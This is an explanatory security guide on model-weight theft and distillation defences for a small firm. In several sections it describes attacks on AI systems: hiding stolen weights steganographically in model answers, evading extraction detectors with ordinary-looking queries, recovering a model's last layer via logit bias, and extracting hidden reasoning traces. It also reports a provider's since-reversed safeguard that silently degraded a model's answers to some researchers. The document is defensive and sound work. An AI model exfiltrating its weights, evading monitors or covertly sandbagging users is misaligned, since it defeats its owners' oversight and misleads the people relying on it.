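Fourfold compression of the trillion-parameter model would leave two bits per parameter. Qwen2-1.5B lost one percentage point at 2.03 bits, so an owner should assume a thief can do at least this well. If the larger model still worked at 1.15 bits, the 116 days would fall to about 17.

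The results for Qwen2-7B, a larger model, were less alarming. At 1.5 bits per parameter its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, and at three bits it scored 65.5%, no better than with an existing method. The researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as much text, though, so more retraining might have restored more of its accuracy. They also suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for Llama-3-70B. They based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not fully test the model's abilities, so the figure is too uncertain to use for setting a cap.

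The researchers then estimated how compression would affect a theft in which an intruder hides the weights inside ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. The number of days needed is

*T* = *Mc* / (*ENs*)

where *M* is the size of the weights in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the number of bits each user receives per day, *N* the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the owner has a probability *p* of detecting the theft on any given day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ.

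For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters that returns only text, the paper's highest estimates for *N* and *s* imply that stealing the weights would take 6,000 days without compression. With a 0.1% chance of detection per day, the thief would succeed about once in 400 attempts. Compressing the weights 32-fold reduces the time to 188 days and raises the chance of success to 83%. If the daily chance of detection were 1%, the chance of success would fall to 15%, so better detection can undo much of the thief's advantage from compression. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that the chance of detection stays the same however much data the thief moves.

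Brown and colleagues also tried to make the weights harder to steal. Retraining a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. They had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records which server a copy came from and when. The mark took a tenth of a second to add and survived ordinary retraining, but they did not test it against deliberate removal. It cannot prevent a theft, but it could help the owner identify which machine to investigate.

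### Checking answers for hidden data

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each is partly random. The randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. If the owner records the seed, a second computer can repeat the calculation to find which token the model should have produced. An intruder who hides data in the answers has to change some of these tokens.

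In a 2025 paper on exfiltration, Rinberg and colleagues propose a system for checking a model's answers. A gateway logs every request, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server re-runs a random sample of requests, and the security team investigates large discrepancies. Checking an answer takes less computing than generating it, because the server can process all the tokens at once.

Computers that haven't been tampered with can also produce different tokens. They round numbers slightly differently depending on their workload, which can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally good. About 2% of tokens in the experiments were uncertain in this way. The system therefore scores how easily rounding could explain each difference. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, it limited the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5%, slowing a theft at least 200-fold.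 The false positive rate is unclear, because the paper gives it as below 10⁻² in one place and as 10⁻²% in another, a hundredfold difference that would greatly affect how many alerts staff have to investigate.

The owner must be able to trust the checking server, the log and the random selection of answers, and must close other routes such as physical theft. The system detects hidden data but does not block it. To prevent a leak, the owner would have to hold back suspicious answers and generate them again.

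Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to combine weak signs from many answers. An alarm with a small chance of error on each answer will eventually go off by mistake if it checks enough of them. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this with a running score that starts at 1. In a simplified example, suppose 10% of normal answers contain a suspicious difference. Each answer with one multiplies the score by 5.5, and each answer without one halves it. For normal traffic the average multiplier is

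0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the score has no tendency to rise. Three suspicious answers in a row bring it to 166, and a fourth takes it past the alarm threshold of 200. The full detector averages seven such scores for different kinds of discrepancy. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs, provided that the model, the software and the mix of requests stay as they were during calibration.

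In tests on four models, the detector caught an attacker with limited knowledge of the system in all 1,000 simulated streams of answers for each model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. It raised no false alarms. The older scoring rule, set to raise an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous, did so on nearly every honest stream. On some models, a better-informed attacker who leaked data slowly escaped detection for all 250 answers of the test.

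Slow leaks matter less for weights than for small secrets. At 0.03 hidden bits per token, leaking a 1 TB model would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. This is a good reason to keep long-lived keys off the serving machines.

### What a small firm can afford

The payments company cannot build enclaves, and the thieves it is likely to face do not justify the expense. It can delete spare copies, remove unnecessary access, require a second login step, use its cloud provider's key service and log every read of the weights. Most of this takes staff time rather than money. A firewall rule that lets the serving machines send data only to the gateway is also cheap. The company can add a software limit on how fast data leaves, but the limit should run on separate network equipment, because an intruder who controls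 a serving machine could switch off a limit running there.

Suppose the document reader's average answer is 1 kB and the company needs to send up to 25 answers a second. With a cap of 25 kB per second, copying out the 8 GB of weights would take 3.7 days, so staff arriving on Monday morning could catch a theft that began on Friday night before it finished. A thief who compressed the weights fourfold would finish in 22 hours. The company therefore needs someone to respond to alarms at weekends, which will probably cost more than the cap.

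Checking the model's answers for hidden data can wait. It needs a second trusted server and must be recalibrated when the model changes, and it makes little sense while someone could download the weights with a stolen password. The fraud scorer is too small for a cap on outgoing data to protect it, so the company should focus on securing the few accounts that can read the weights file.

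## Spotting attempts to copy a model through its query interface

Encryption and egress limits protect the weights file, but they cannot stop customers from collecting the answers they pay for. To prevent extraction, the owner has to identify which customers are using those answers to train a surrogate model.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities without permission. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

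Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

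The companies focused on valuable skills such as writing software and using tools. DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which provides worked examples as well as answers for training a surrogate model.

In April, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. They say the six companies have extracted billions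 of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, sending queries directly, through cloud providers and through resellers that strip out identifying data. The companies' software switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day. A spokesperson said that distillation is a common and neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The agencies accept that the technique is legitimate in itself, so the dispute is over permission. Anthropic says the campaigns broke its terms of service.

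Outsiders can check little of the evidence. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it has not released its logs. The agencies say DeepSeek copied models between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They describe the Chinese government only as "likely" aware, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they present no direct evidence of state direction. A model owner does not need to settle these questions, because any competitor could use the same methods.

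### What to log

Anthropic and the agencies describe much the same warning signs. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation, so the log should include enough detail for someone to distinguish copying attempts from legitimate use later.

| Signal | What to record | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Queries per hour, and use compared with what the subscription allows | A firm is digitising its archive |
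| Sudden heavy use | Time from registration to the account's first day at its limit | A customer is moving from another supplier |
| Repetition | Queries that differ by only a few words | The customer's software fills in a template |
| Narrow topics | Share of queries about one task | The customer is a specialist |
| Requests for reasoning | Prompts that ask for the steps behind a finished answer | An auditor needs to see the working |
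| Payment and registration | Cards, phone numbers and email domains that accounts share | Subsidiaries share a finance department |
| Timing | Accounts that start, pause and stop together | Several customers schedule jobs for midnight |
| Network data | Addresses that accounts share, and the number each account uses | Staff travel or connect through a company network |

The payments company has to adapt this list to its document reader, whose queries are documents. Repetition might mean thousands of invoices with the same layout but different names and amounts. The sign about requests for reasoning doesn't apply, because the document reader returns only names, dates and amounts. The documents contain personal data, so the company should delete them sooner than the records of volume, timing and payment.

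### Why linking accounts matters

A single query reveals very little about whether someone is trying to copy a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt, which any business might send, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data. Anthropic recognised a campaign when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

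A single account may not reveal much either. Anthropic's figures average about 690 exchanges per account, which is modest for a business customer. Limits on each account therefore do little against someone who can open more accounts. *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (Dekker, 2026) describes sellers who pool free accounts to get around such limits and resell the combined access.

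Suppose an extractor needs 200,000 answers to copy the document reader. It opens 40 accounts, sends 100 documents a day from each, and replaces every account after ten days. Each account looks like a small accounting firm and never sends more than 1,000 documents. If the reader handles 300,000 documents a day, the campaign is 1.3% of its traffic. The extractor finishes in 50 days. If the company can link the accounts, however, it sees one customer sending 4,000 documents a day and replacing its accounts every ten days.

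To link accounts, the company can build a network that connects any two accounts with a shared feature. Rare features should count for more than common ones. A payment card shared by three accounts is strong evidence of a connection, while a cloud provider's network address shared by 3,000 accounts is almost none. Requiring two different kinds of match, such as a card and synchronised timing, helps keep unrelated customers apart. The company has to keep the records after accounts close, or each replacement account will look like a new customer.

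The company should then count answers for each linked group. The four-hour containment target was based on ten accounts working at full speed, and it doesn't help against a campaign that lasts weeks. An alert at 50,000 answers, a quarter of what the extractor needs, would come on the thirteenth day of the slow campaign.

Resellers make linking harder because they may pass on thousands of customers' requests under one account. The payments company could require its resellers to attach a stable, anonymous customer number to each request. Extractors can also spread their queries over several providers, so the agencies recommend that providers compare what they see. SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established way to do this and that the agencies do not specify who should set one up.

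### Comparing traffic with past traffic

After linking accounts, a defender still needs a way to tell an extractor's queries from a customer's. In 2019, Mika Juuti and colleagues introduced PRADA, a detector that judged streams of queries instead of single ones. It measured how far each query lay from the most similar earlier ones and raised an alarm when those distances stopped following a bell curve. PRADA's developers designed it for image models, and it works badly on text. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) found that it flagged 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance.

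Their own detector keeps PRADA's idea but uses a different statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A small language model first turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for queries with similar meanings. The detector then compares a window of 1,500 queries with a sample of past harmless queries. The window can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service.

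The comparison depends on a similarity score, *k*, for each pair of queries. The score is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a harmless sample *X* of *m* queries and a new window *Y* of *n* queries,

MMD² = [1 / *m*(*m* − 1)] Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + [1 / *n*(*n* − 1)] Σ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) − [2 / *mn*] Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out each query's comparison with itself. In words, the score is the average similarity within the harmless sample, plus the average similarity within the new window, minus twice the average similarity between the two.

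Suppose normal queries have an average similarity of 0.3 to each other. A window of normal queries then scores 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. An extractor's queries are all about one task, so their average similarity to each other might be 0.6, while their similarity to normal traffic stays at 0.3. A window of those queries scores 0.3 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3.

The detector repeats the comparison with 20 harmless samples and averages the results. To set the alarm threshold, it compares harmless samples with each other 1,000 times and takes the score that 95% of those comparisons fall below. The owner therefore needs no examples of attacks, which most owners don't have. The detector flagged far fewer harmless windows than the 5% this threshold would suggest, probably because averaging 20 comparisons makes a window's score steadier than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

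Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 pairings of normal queries with attack queries from four extraction methods. They also tested it on windows that mixed the two. The table compares their detector with PRADA, which they adapted to use the same embeddings, and with Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a query lies from the centre of normal traffic.

| Detector | Harmless windows flagged | Caught at 5% attack queries | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
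|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD misses more attacks when the attacker's share of queries is 5% because the score shrinks with the square of that share. If a window of only attack queries scores 0.3, a window with 10% attack queries scores 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.003 on average, and one with 5% scores 0.00075. Random variation in the score falls roughly in proportion to the window's size, so catching half the share with the same reliability requires a window about four times as large. On five of the pairings, windows of 100 queries caught only 4.8% of cases with a 10% attacker share, compared with 93.6% for windows of 1,500.

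An attacker who knows about the detector can choose queries that look more normal. The researchers tested this on one model, which judges film reviews. Detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the surrogate's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. A more determined attacker might find a better compromise between evasion and accuracy.

Attacker queries in the supposedly harmless reference traffic can be a bigger problem. When 5% of the reference queries came from an attacker, the detector flagged 62.7% of clean windows. At 10%, it flagged 93.9% of clean windows and caught none of the windows with a 10% attacker share, because those now looked normal. If the agencies are right that the campaigns began in 2024, a large provider's traffic history may already contain queries from them. The payments company can avoid this by taking reference documents only from customers it has known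 for years and checking new documents before adding them.

### How many alarms are false

A false positive rate of 0.3% sounds negligible, but a busy service has many harmless windows. Ten million queries a day fill about 6,667 windows. Suppose one window in 1,000 is contaminated, with a 10% attacker share:

- contaminated windows: 6,667 / 1,000 ≈ 6.7, of which the detector catches 93.7%, or about 6
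- clean windows: about 6,660, of which it wrongly flags 0.3%, or about 20

So roughly three in four of the 26 daily alarms are false. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, they use up 13 hours of staff time a day. With Mahalanobis distance, the same traffic would produce about 950 false alarms a day, too many for staff to read. The 0.3% false alarm rate is uncertain because it varied by 0.3 percentage points between repetitions of the experiment. A true rate of 0.6% would double the false alarms to 40 a day.

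The document reader processes 300,000 documents a day, which fill only 200 windows and produce about four false alarms a week. The company can manage that many, but if somebody tries to copy the reader once a year, staff will investigate more than 200 false alarms for each real attempt. The first response to an alarm therefore has to take little effort and must not hurt the customer.

Windows of mixed traffic would also miss the slow campaign, whose share is only 1.3%. Windows built from one linked group would contain only the extractor's documents, and the first would fill in nine hours. But honest customers also differ from the average. A hospital that sends only medical invoices could set off the alarm every time, and the 0.3% rate would no longer apply. The company should therefore compare established customers with their own past traffic. It can compare new accounts with the first few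 weeks of traffic from earlier customers who turned out to be genuine.

### Extractors who ask ordinary questions

All these methods assume that an extractor's queries differ from a customer's. In October 2026 Shuze Liu, who had led the work on the MMD detector, published a broader test of that assumption with another team. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction methods and ten defences under matched conditions. Earlier studies had used different models, data and numbers of queries, so nobody could tell whether an attack succeeded because of its method or the number of queries it used.

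The attacker in the benchmark sees only the model's text answers and can usually send 1,000 queries. In the tests of defences, the victim is Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model with 72 billion parameters. The surrogate, which is the attacker's copy, starts as a model from the same family about a tenth of the size. Of the ten defences, three inspect queries, three alter answers to make them less useful for training, three hide signals in the answers that help trace their origin, and one checks whether a finished model was derived from the victim.

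The researchers tested the query detectors on two attacks. SeqKD takes its queries from a fixed pool, four-fifths of it prompts that real people typed to chatbots. QEDKS starts with three questions, produces 498 more from templates, and then asks 499 follow-up questions based on the answers. They divided each attack into 20 batches of 50 queries.

The MMD detector flagged all 20 QEDKS batches and no SeqKD batches. SEAT, which checks for suspiciously similar pairs of queries, flagged all the QEDKS batches and one SeqKD batch. PRADA flagged one SeqKD batch and no QEDKS batches.

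The formula suggests that the detector misses attacks when an extractor's queries have the same mix of topics and wording as the customers' queries, because the expected score is then zero, whatever the window size. The small batches are probably not the main reason for the misses, since they contained only attack queries and the same detector reliably caught QEDKS.

However, this test measured false positives on only four harmless batches, so the rate could only be a multiple of 25%. MMD's 0% here is therefore much weaker evidence of a low rate than the 0.3% from the earlier experiments.

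It is also unclear how much the undetected attack, SeqKD, copied. In a separate comparison using Llama models, its surrogate averaged 60.7% on six standard tests after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000, so the extra answers produced no measurable gain on those tests. In the Qwen experiments, the surrogate from the easily detected QEDKS attack scored 63.3%, compared with 57.6% for SeqKD. With the Llama models and 1,000 queries, however, SeqKD did slightly better. An attacker who wants to copy a particular skill may have to ask narrow questions about it, which are easier to spot.

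The campaigns that Anthropic reported fit this pattern, but others that used more varied queries may have gone undetected. A proxy service could keep its customers' questions and the model's answers and sell them for training. Those questions would be genuine, so only the links between the accounts could reveal the service.

### Acting on an alarm

Whoever receives an alarm should first check the customer's record for a simple explanation. The customer may have launched a product, bought another firm or told the sales team about a large archive. This check takes a few minutes and will probably resolve most false alarms.

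If it doesn't, the next check is how many answers the linked group has already received. A group that has 150,000 of the 200,000 answers needed to copy the model should be dealt with before Monday, while one with 5,000 can wait until then. Reading a sample of the queries also helps. Real invoices come from existing suppliers, their totals usually add up, and the scans vary in quality. Thousands of clean invoices from suppliers that appear in no business register suggest that somebody generated them to query the model.

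While staff investigate, the company can cap the account at its usual query volume, so that a genuine customer can keep working without letting an extractor speed up. The company then asks the customer to verify who it is and what it uses the answers for. Company registration, a bank account in the customer's name and a short call with someone who uses the product are hard to fake 40 times. The payments company already makes similar checks on merchants, so its staff know how to do them. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because those were the routes people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

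Verification works better if it comes before heavy use. Suppose the company limits new accounts to 500 answers an hour and raises the limit to 5,000 once it has verified the customer. Ten unverified accounts would then need 40 hours, instead of four, to collect 200,000 answers. An extractor could cut the time back to four hours by opening 100 accounts, but so many new accounts working at their limit would be easier to link. Honest customers with a large archive to process can avoid the delay by verifying on the first day.

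Once the company is confident that a group is copying the model, it should block all the group's accounts at the same time. If it blocks them one at a time, the group learns which accounts the company has found and replaces them. But waiting to identify every account gives the group more answers from the model, so the plan should set a limit, say 100,000 answers, at which the engineer on duty blocks every account found so far. Staff should save the logs before blocking any accounts.

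Some blocks will be mistakes. SecureWorld warns that rules about behaviour can mistake a large customer or a benchmarking project for a distillation campaign, or the reverse. For a customer that relies on the document reader, a mistaken block is an outage, and the reader's RTO is four hours. The company should therefore give blocked customers a phone number that someone answers at weekends, and have a person who did not order the block review it within those four hours. It could also require a manager's approval before blocking customers with a contract and a long history.

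The payments company's own model provider could also mistake it for an attacker. The company's support assistant sends a rented model thousands of similar prompts a day about one narrow subject, and distillation traffic looks much the same. An automatic block would stop the assistant as surely as a server failure. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice for US water utilities, suggests asking AI vendors how they detect and respond to account abuse and data extraction. The payments company should ask its provider the same question, explain what the assistant does and how much traffic to expect, and get the name of someone who can lift a block within the assistant's five-hour RTO.

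## Making a model's answers less useful for copying it

Query detectors can miss extractors who ask the same kinds of questions as ordinary customers. The owner can still make each answer less useful to extractors by leaving out information that customers don't need or by changing the answers so that a surrogate learns less from them.

### What an answer gives away

Every answer contains a final result, such as a paragraph of text or the total on an invoice, and the owner cannot withhold it without closing the service. Some interfaces also return probabilities, which show how close the model came to answering differently. Models that work through a problem in steps may return those steps too.

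An extractor needs 21 full-precision probabilities to copy the 20-input spam filter described earlier. If the API rounds them to two decimal places, a reported 0.73 could be anything from 0.725 to 0.735, so the value in the extractor's equation, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), could be from 0.97 to 1.02. The extractor then needs extra queries to average out the errors. If the API returns only "spam" or "not spam", with a cutoff of 50%, each query shows only whether that value is above or below zero. Copying the filter is still possible but takes far more queries.

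An extractor gets only what the API returns, but a company that distils its own model has no such limit. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that authorised distillation can train the smaller model on the larger one's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

The payments company's document reader returns only names, dates and amounts, so the company has little left to withhold. If customers ask for a confidence score on each field, the company could instead mark the fields a person should check.

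### How researchers copied part of OpenAI's models

In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that the extra information in an API's answers could reveal some of a large model's actual weights. The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The internal list is much shorter than the vocabulary. One family of models the paper mentions has between 4,096 and 8,192 internal numbers and 32,000 tokens. In symbols,

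**s** = **Wh**

where **h** is the internal list, **W** holds the weights of the last layer and **s** is the list of scores.

If **h** has 2,048 numbers, at most 2,048 lists of scores can be independent, and any further list is a weighted sum of those. Someone who collects enough lists can therefore find the length of **h** by counting how many are independent. They can also use the same lists to recover **W**, except for a transformation that cannot be determined from the scores.

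OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. The researchers combined the two features to work out the missing scores. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the exact length of the internal list of numbers that GPT-3.5 Turbo feeds into its last layer.

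OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, with measures like those the paper proposes. A provider can remove logit bias, replace it with a list of banned tokens, or refuse requests that use it together with probabilities. Each option removes something developers use, for example to keep a model's output in a fixed format. Hiding the probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack. The most efficient version without them still worked, but it needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25, about 15 times as many.

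The attack recovered one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the others. Distillation is the greater threat for most owners because it copies what customers pay for.

### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning steps are especially useful for copying a model because the copy can learn from them how to reach an answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which another team trained a small model on answers from GPT-5.4 mini, whose full reasoning OpenAI hides. Trained on the answers alone, the small model solved 68.4% of a set of mathematics problems. It solved 76.0% when the team added approximate reasoning, reconstructed from the answers and OpenAI's summaries of the reasoning, so even summaries can help someone copy a model.

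Anthropic says that Moonshot also tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning in the later part of its campaign. The Claude 4 models return a summary of the reasoning, although customers pay for all of it, as Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains. The full version comes back as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's software stores and returns with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning.

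Encryption alone did not keep the reasoning secret. Panfilov and colleagues could recover it from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google until they reported the problem to the companies. They recommended tying each encrypted block of reasoning to the user and conversation it came from.

Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* says that, for its newer models, the API checks whether a block of reasoning has come back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can have the API drop the block instead, but Claude then answers without that reasoning and may use many more tokens. Anthropic introduced the check because people trying to copy a model often alter earlier messages to get at its reasoning.

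The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among new accounts. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked account. That makes it harder for an extractor to move collected conversations to a new account after a ban.

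Legitimate software can fail the check too. Many programs shorten long conversations to save money, insert reminders into earlier turns or change the available tools partway through. Suppose the payments company's support assistant runs on Fable 5.2 and replaces card numbers in old messages with asterisks. Each replacement would make the next request fail, even though every server looked healthy. The company should mask the numbers before sending them to Claude. If a secret does get into the conversation, Anthropic's developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, says to remove it along with every later thinking block. Anthropic also offers tools for shortening conversations and changing tools without failing the check.

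Backup accounts need testing as well. If the assistant runs on Opus 5.5 through an account opened in 2025, the check does not apply, but it would apply to a spare account opened in October. The same software could therefore start failing when the company switches to the spare account.

### Giving different accounts the same random numbers

Even if a provider hides a model's reasoning, others can still train on its final answers, so researchers have looked for ways to make those answers less useful for training. Antidistillation sampling, for example, steers a model towards tokens that should increase the errors of a surrogate model trained on them, but it also changes the answers that honest customers receive.

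Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, propose a method, LADS, that avoids this for anyone with a single account. It relies on the randomness in how a model generates text. Ask a model the same question ten times and it will usually give ten different answers, which teach a surrogate more than ten copies of one answer would. LADS reduces this variety between accounts but not within them:

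1. The system sorts each query into a group of queries with similar meanings.
2. It counts how many queries the account has sent in that group.
3. It uses the group and the count to choose the seed for the model's random choices.
4. The model generates its answer from that seed in the usual way.

A customer's first and second questions about compound interest get different seeds, so the answers vary as they normally would. But every account's first question about compound interest gets the same seed, so someone trying to copy the model by spreading similar questions over 40 accounts will tend to get 40 similar answers.

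The paper uses the gap between a surrogate's error on its training data and its error on new data to estimate the damage. If *K* accounts each collect *T* independent answers, the upper limit on this gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(*KT*). In the simplest case, where the model takes no query and only produces samples, every account gets the same *T* outputs. The limit then shrinks only as 1/√*T*, which makes it √*K* times larger, or about 6.3 times larger for 40 accounts. The effect weakens as the extractor's queries spread over more groups.

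To test LADS on language models, Diao and colleagues had a large Qwen model answer ten versions of each question and trained smaller models on the answers. They gave similar questions the same seed only 70% of the time to simulate sorting errors. GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Test | Surrogate | Before training | Trained on normal answers | Trained on LADS answers |
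|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

LADS removed between 19% and 44% of the improvement from copying. That would slow an extractor down, but every surrogate still improved a lot.

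The image tests suggest that LADS may depend on accurate sorting. The researchers simulated 50 accounts that collected a million images, then scored the surrogate's own images by how much they differed from real ones, so a higher score means worse images. With perfect sorting and fully shared random numbers, the score rose from 8.5 to 29.8. With sorting accuracy and sharing both at 70%, it rose only to 9.2.

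An extractor could also get around LADS, as Diao and colleagues acknowledge, by sending all similar questions from one account, although this would make the account easier to spot. They also warn that researchers who legitimately use many accounts would get less varied answers, and suggest giving them separate access. LADS would not help the document reader, because every account should get the same total from the same invoice.

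### How altered answers performed in the October benchmark

In their October 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested three methods that alter the answers themselves: antidistillation sampling; DOGe, which retrains the model's last layer so that a surrogate learns less from its answers; and trace rewriting, which rewrites each complete answer before the customer gets it. They did not test LADS. They used each method against SeqKD and QEDKS, the two attacks from the detector tests, and against SODA, which trains the surrogate to prefer the victim's answers to its own. The last three columns show the change in the surrogate's average accuracy, in percentage points.

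| Attack | Accuracy from normal answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | 57.7% | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Antidistillation sampling clearly hurt QEDKS, but the SODA surrogate did slightly better with it than without it. Trace rewriting lowered accuracy for all three attacks, but by less than one point each. The benchmark gives no margins of error, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

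Liu and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, DistillGuard, tested such defences using only one method of training the surrogate. They also cite *The distillation game* (2026) for its work on extractors who adapt their training to a defence. An owner who tests against one fixed attack could easily overestimate the protection.

These results do not justify giving customers worse answers. One altered digit from the document reader could make a customer pay the wrong amount, so the company should keep its answers unaltered and put the effort into verifying accounts.

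### The dispute over hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

A provider that weakens some answers also has to decide whether to tell the customer. An extractor who sees a notice can throw away the weakened answer and try other wording. Without a notice, an honest customer flagged by mistake cannot complain or switch to another model.

Anthropic faced this choice when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to the model's system card (Anthropic's published description of its abilities and safeguards), as quoted in the essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a hidden safeguard applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic planned to make Claude less effective at this work without telling the user, by methods such as modifying prompts or adjusting the model, and expected to affect about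 0.03% of traffic. Some accounts of the dispute that followed describe the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation, but the safeguard for suspected distillation was visible. In those cases an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user.

The essay argues that researchers near the boundary, including many who work on AI safety, could no longer tell whether a poor answer was deliberate. Anthropic would also lose the complaints that had helped it make earlier safeguards more accurate, because users could not see the mistakes to report them.

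Anthropic apologised within days and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them. Anthropic said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner. It changed the safeguard so that flagged requests visibly went to Opus 4.8, as suspected distillation requests already did. The visible version probably catches more honest requests, but those customers at least know what has happened.

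The payments company should ask its provider whether it ever weakens answers without notice. It should also log every visible switch to another model. If the support assistant falls below its target of answering 90% of common questions correctly, the company can check the log to see whether a safeguard could be the cause.

### Reported delays at Chinese AI companies

The best evidence that restrictions slow model extraction comes from the Chinese companies that US developers have accused of distillation. Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that Z.AI had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5. An unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Reuters report carried by The Business Times, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot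 also told Reuters that safeguards had slowed the company's work (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026).

Limits on computing power make it hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the safeguards. Since 19 November, a US rule has required overseas data centres to get a licence before supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published its report, so it probably explains little of the delay up to then, but it could matter much more from now on. One of Reuters' sources said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely.

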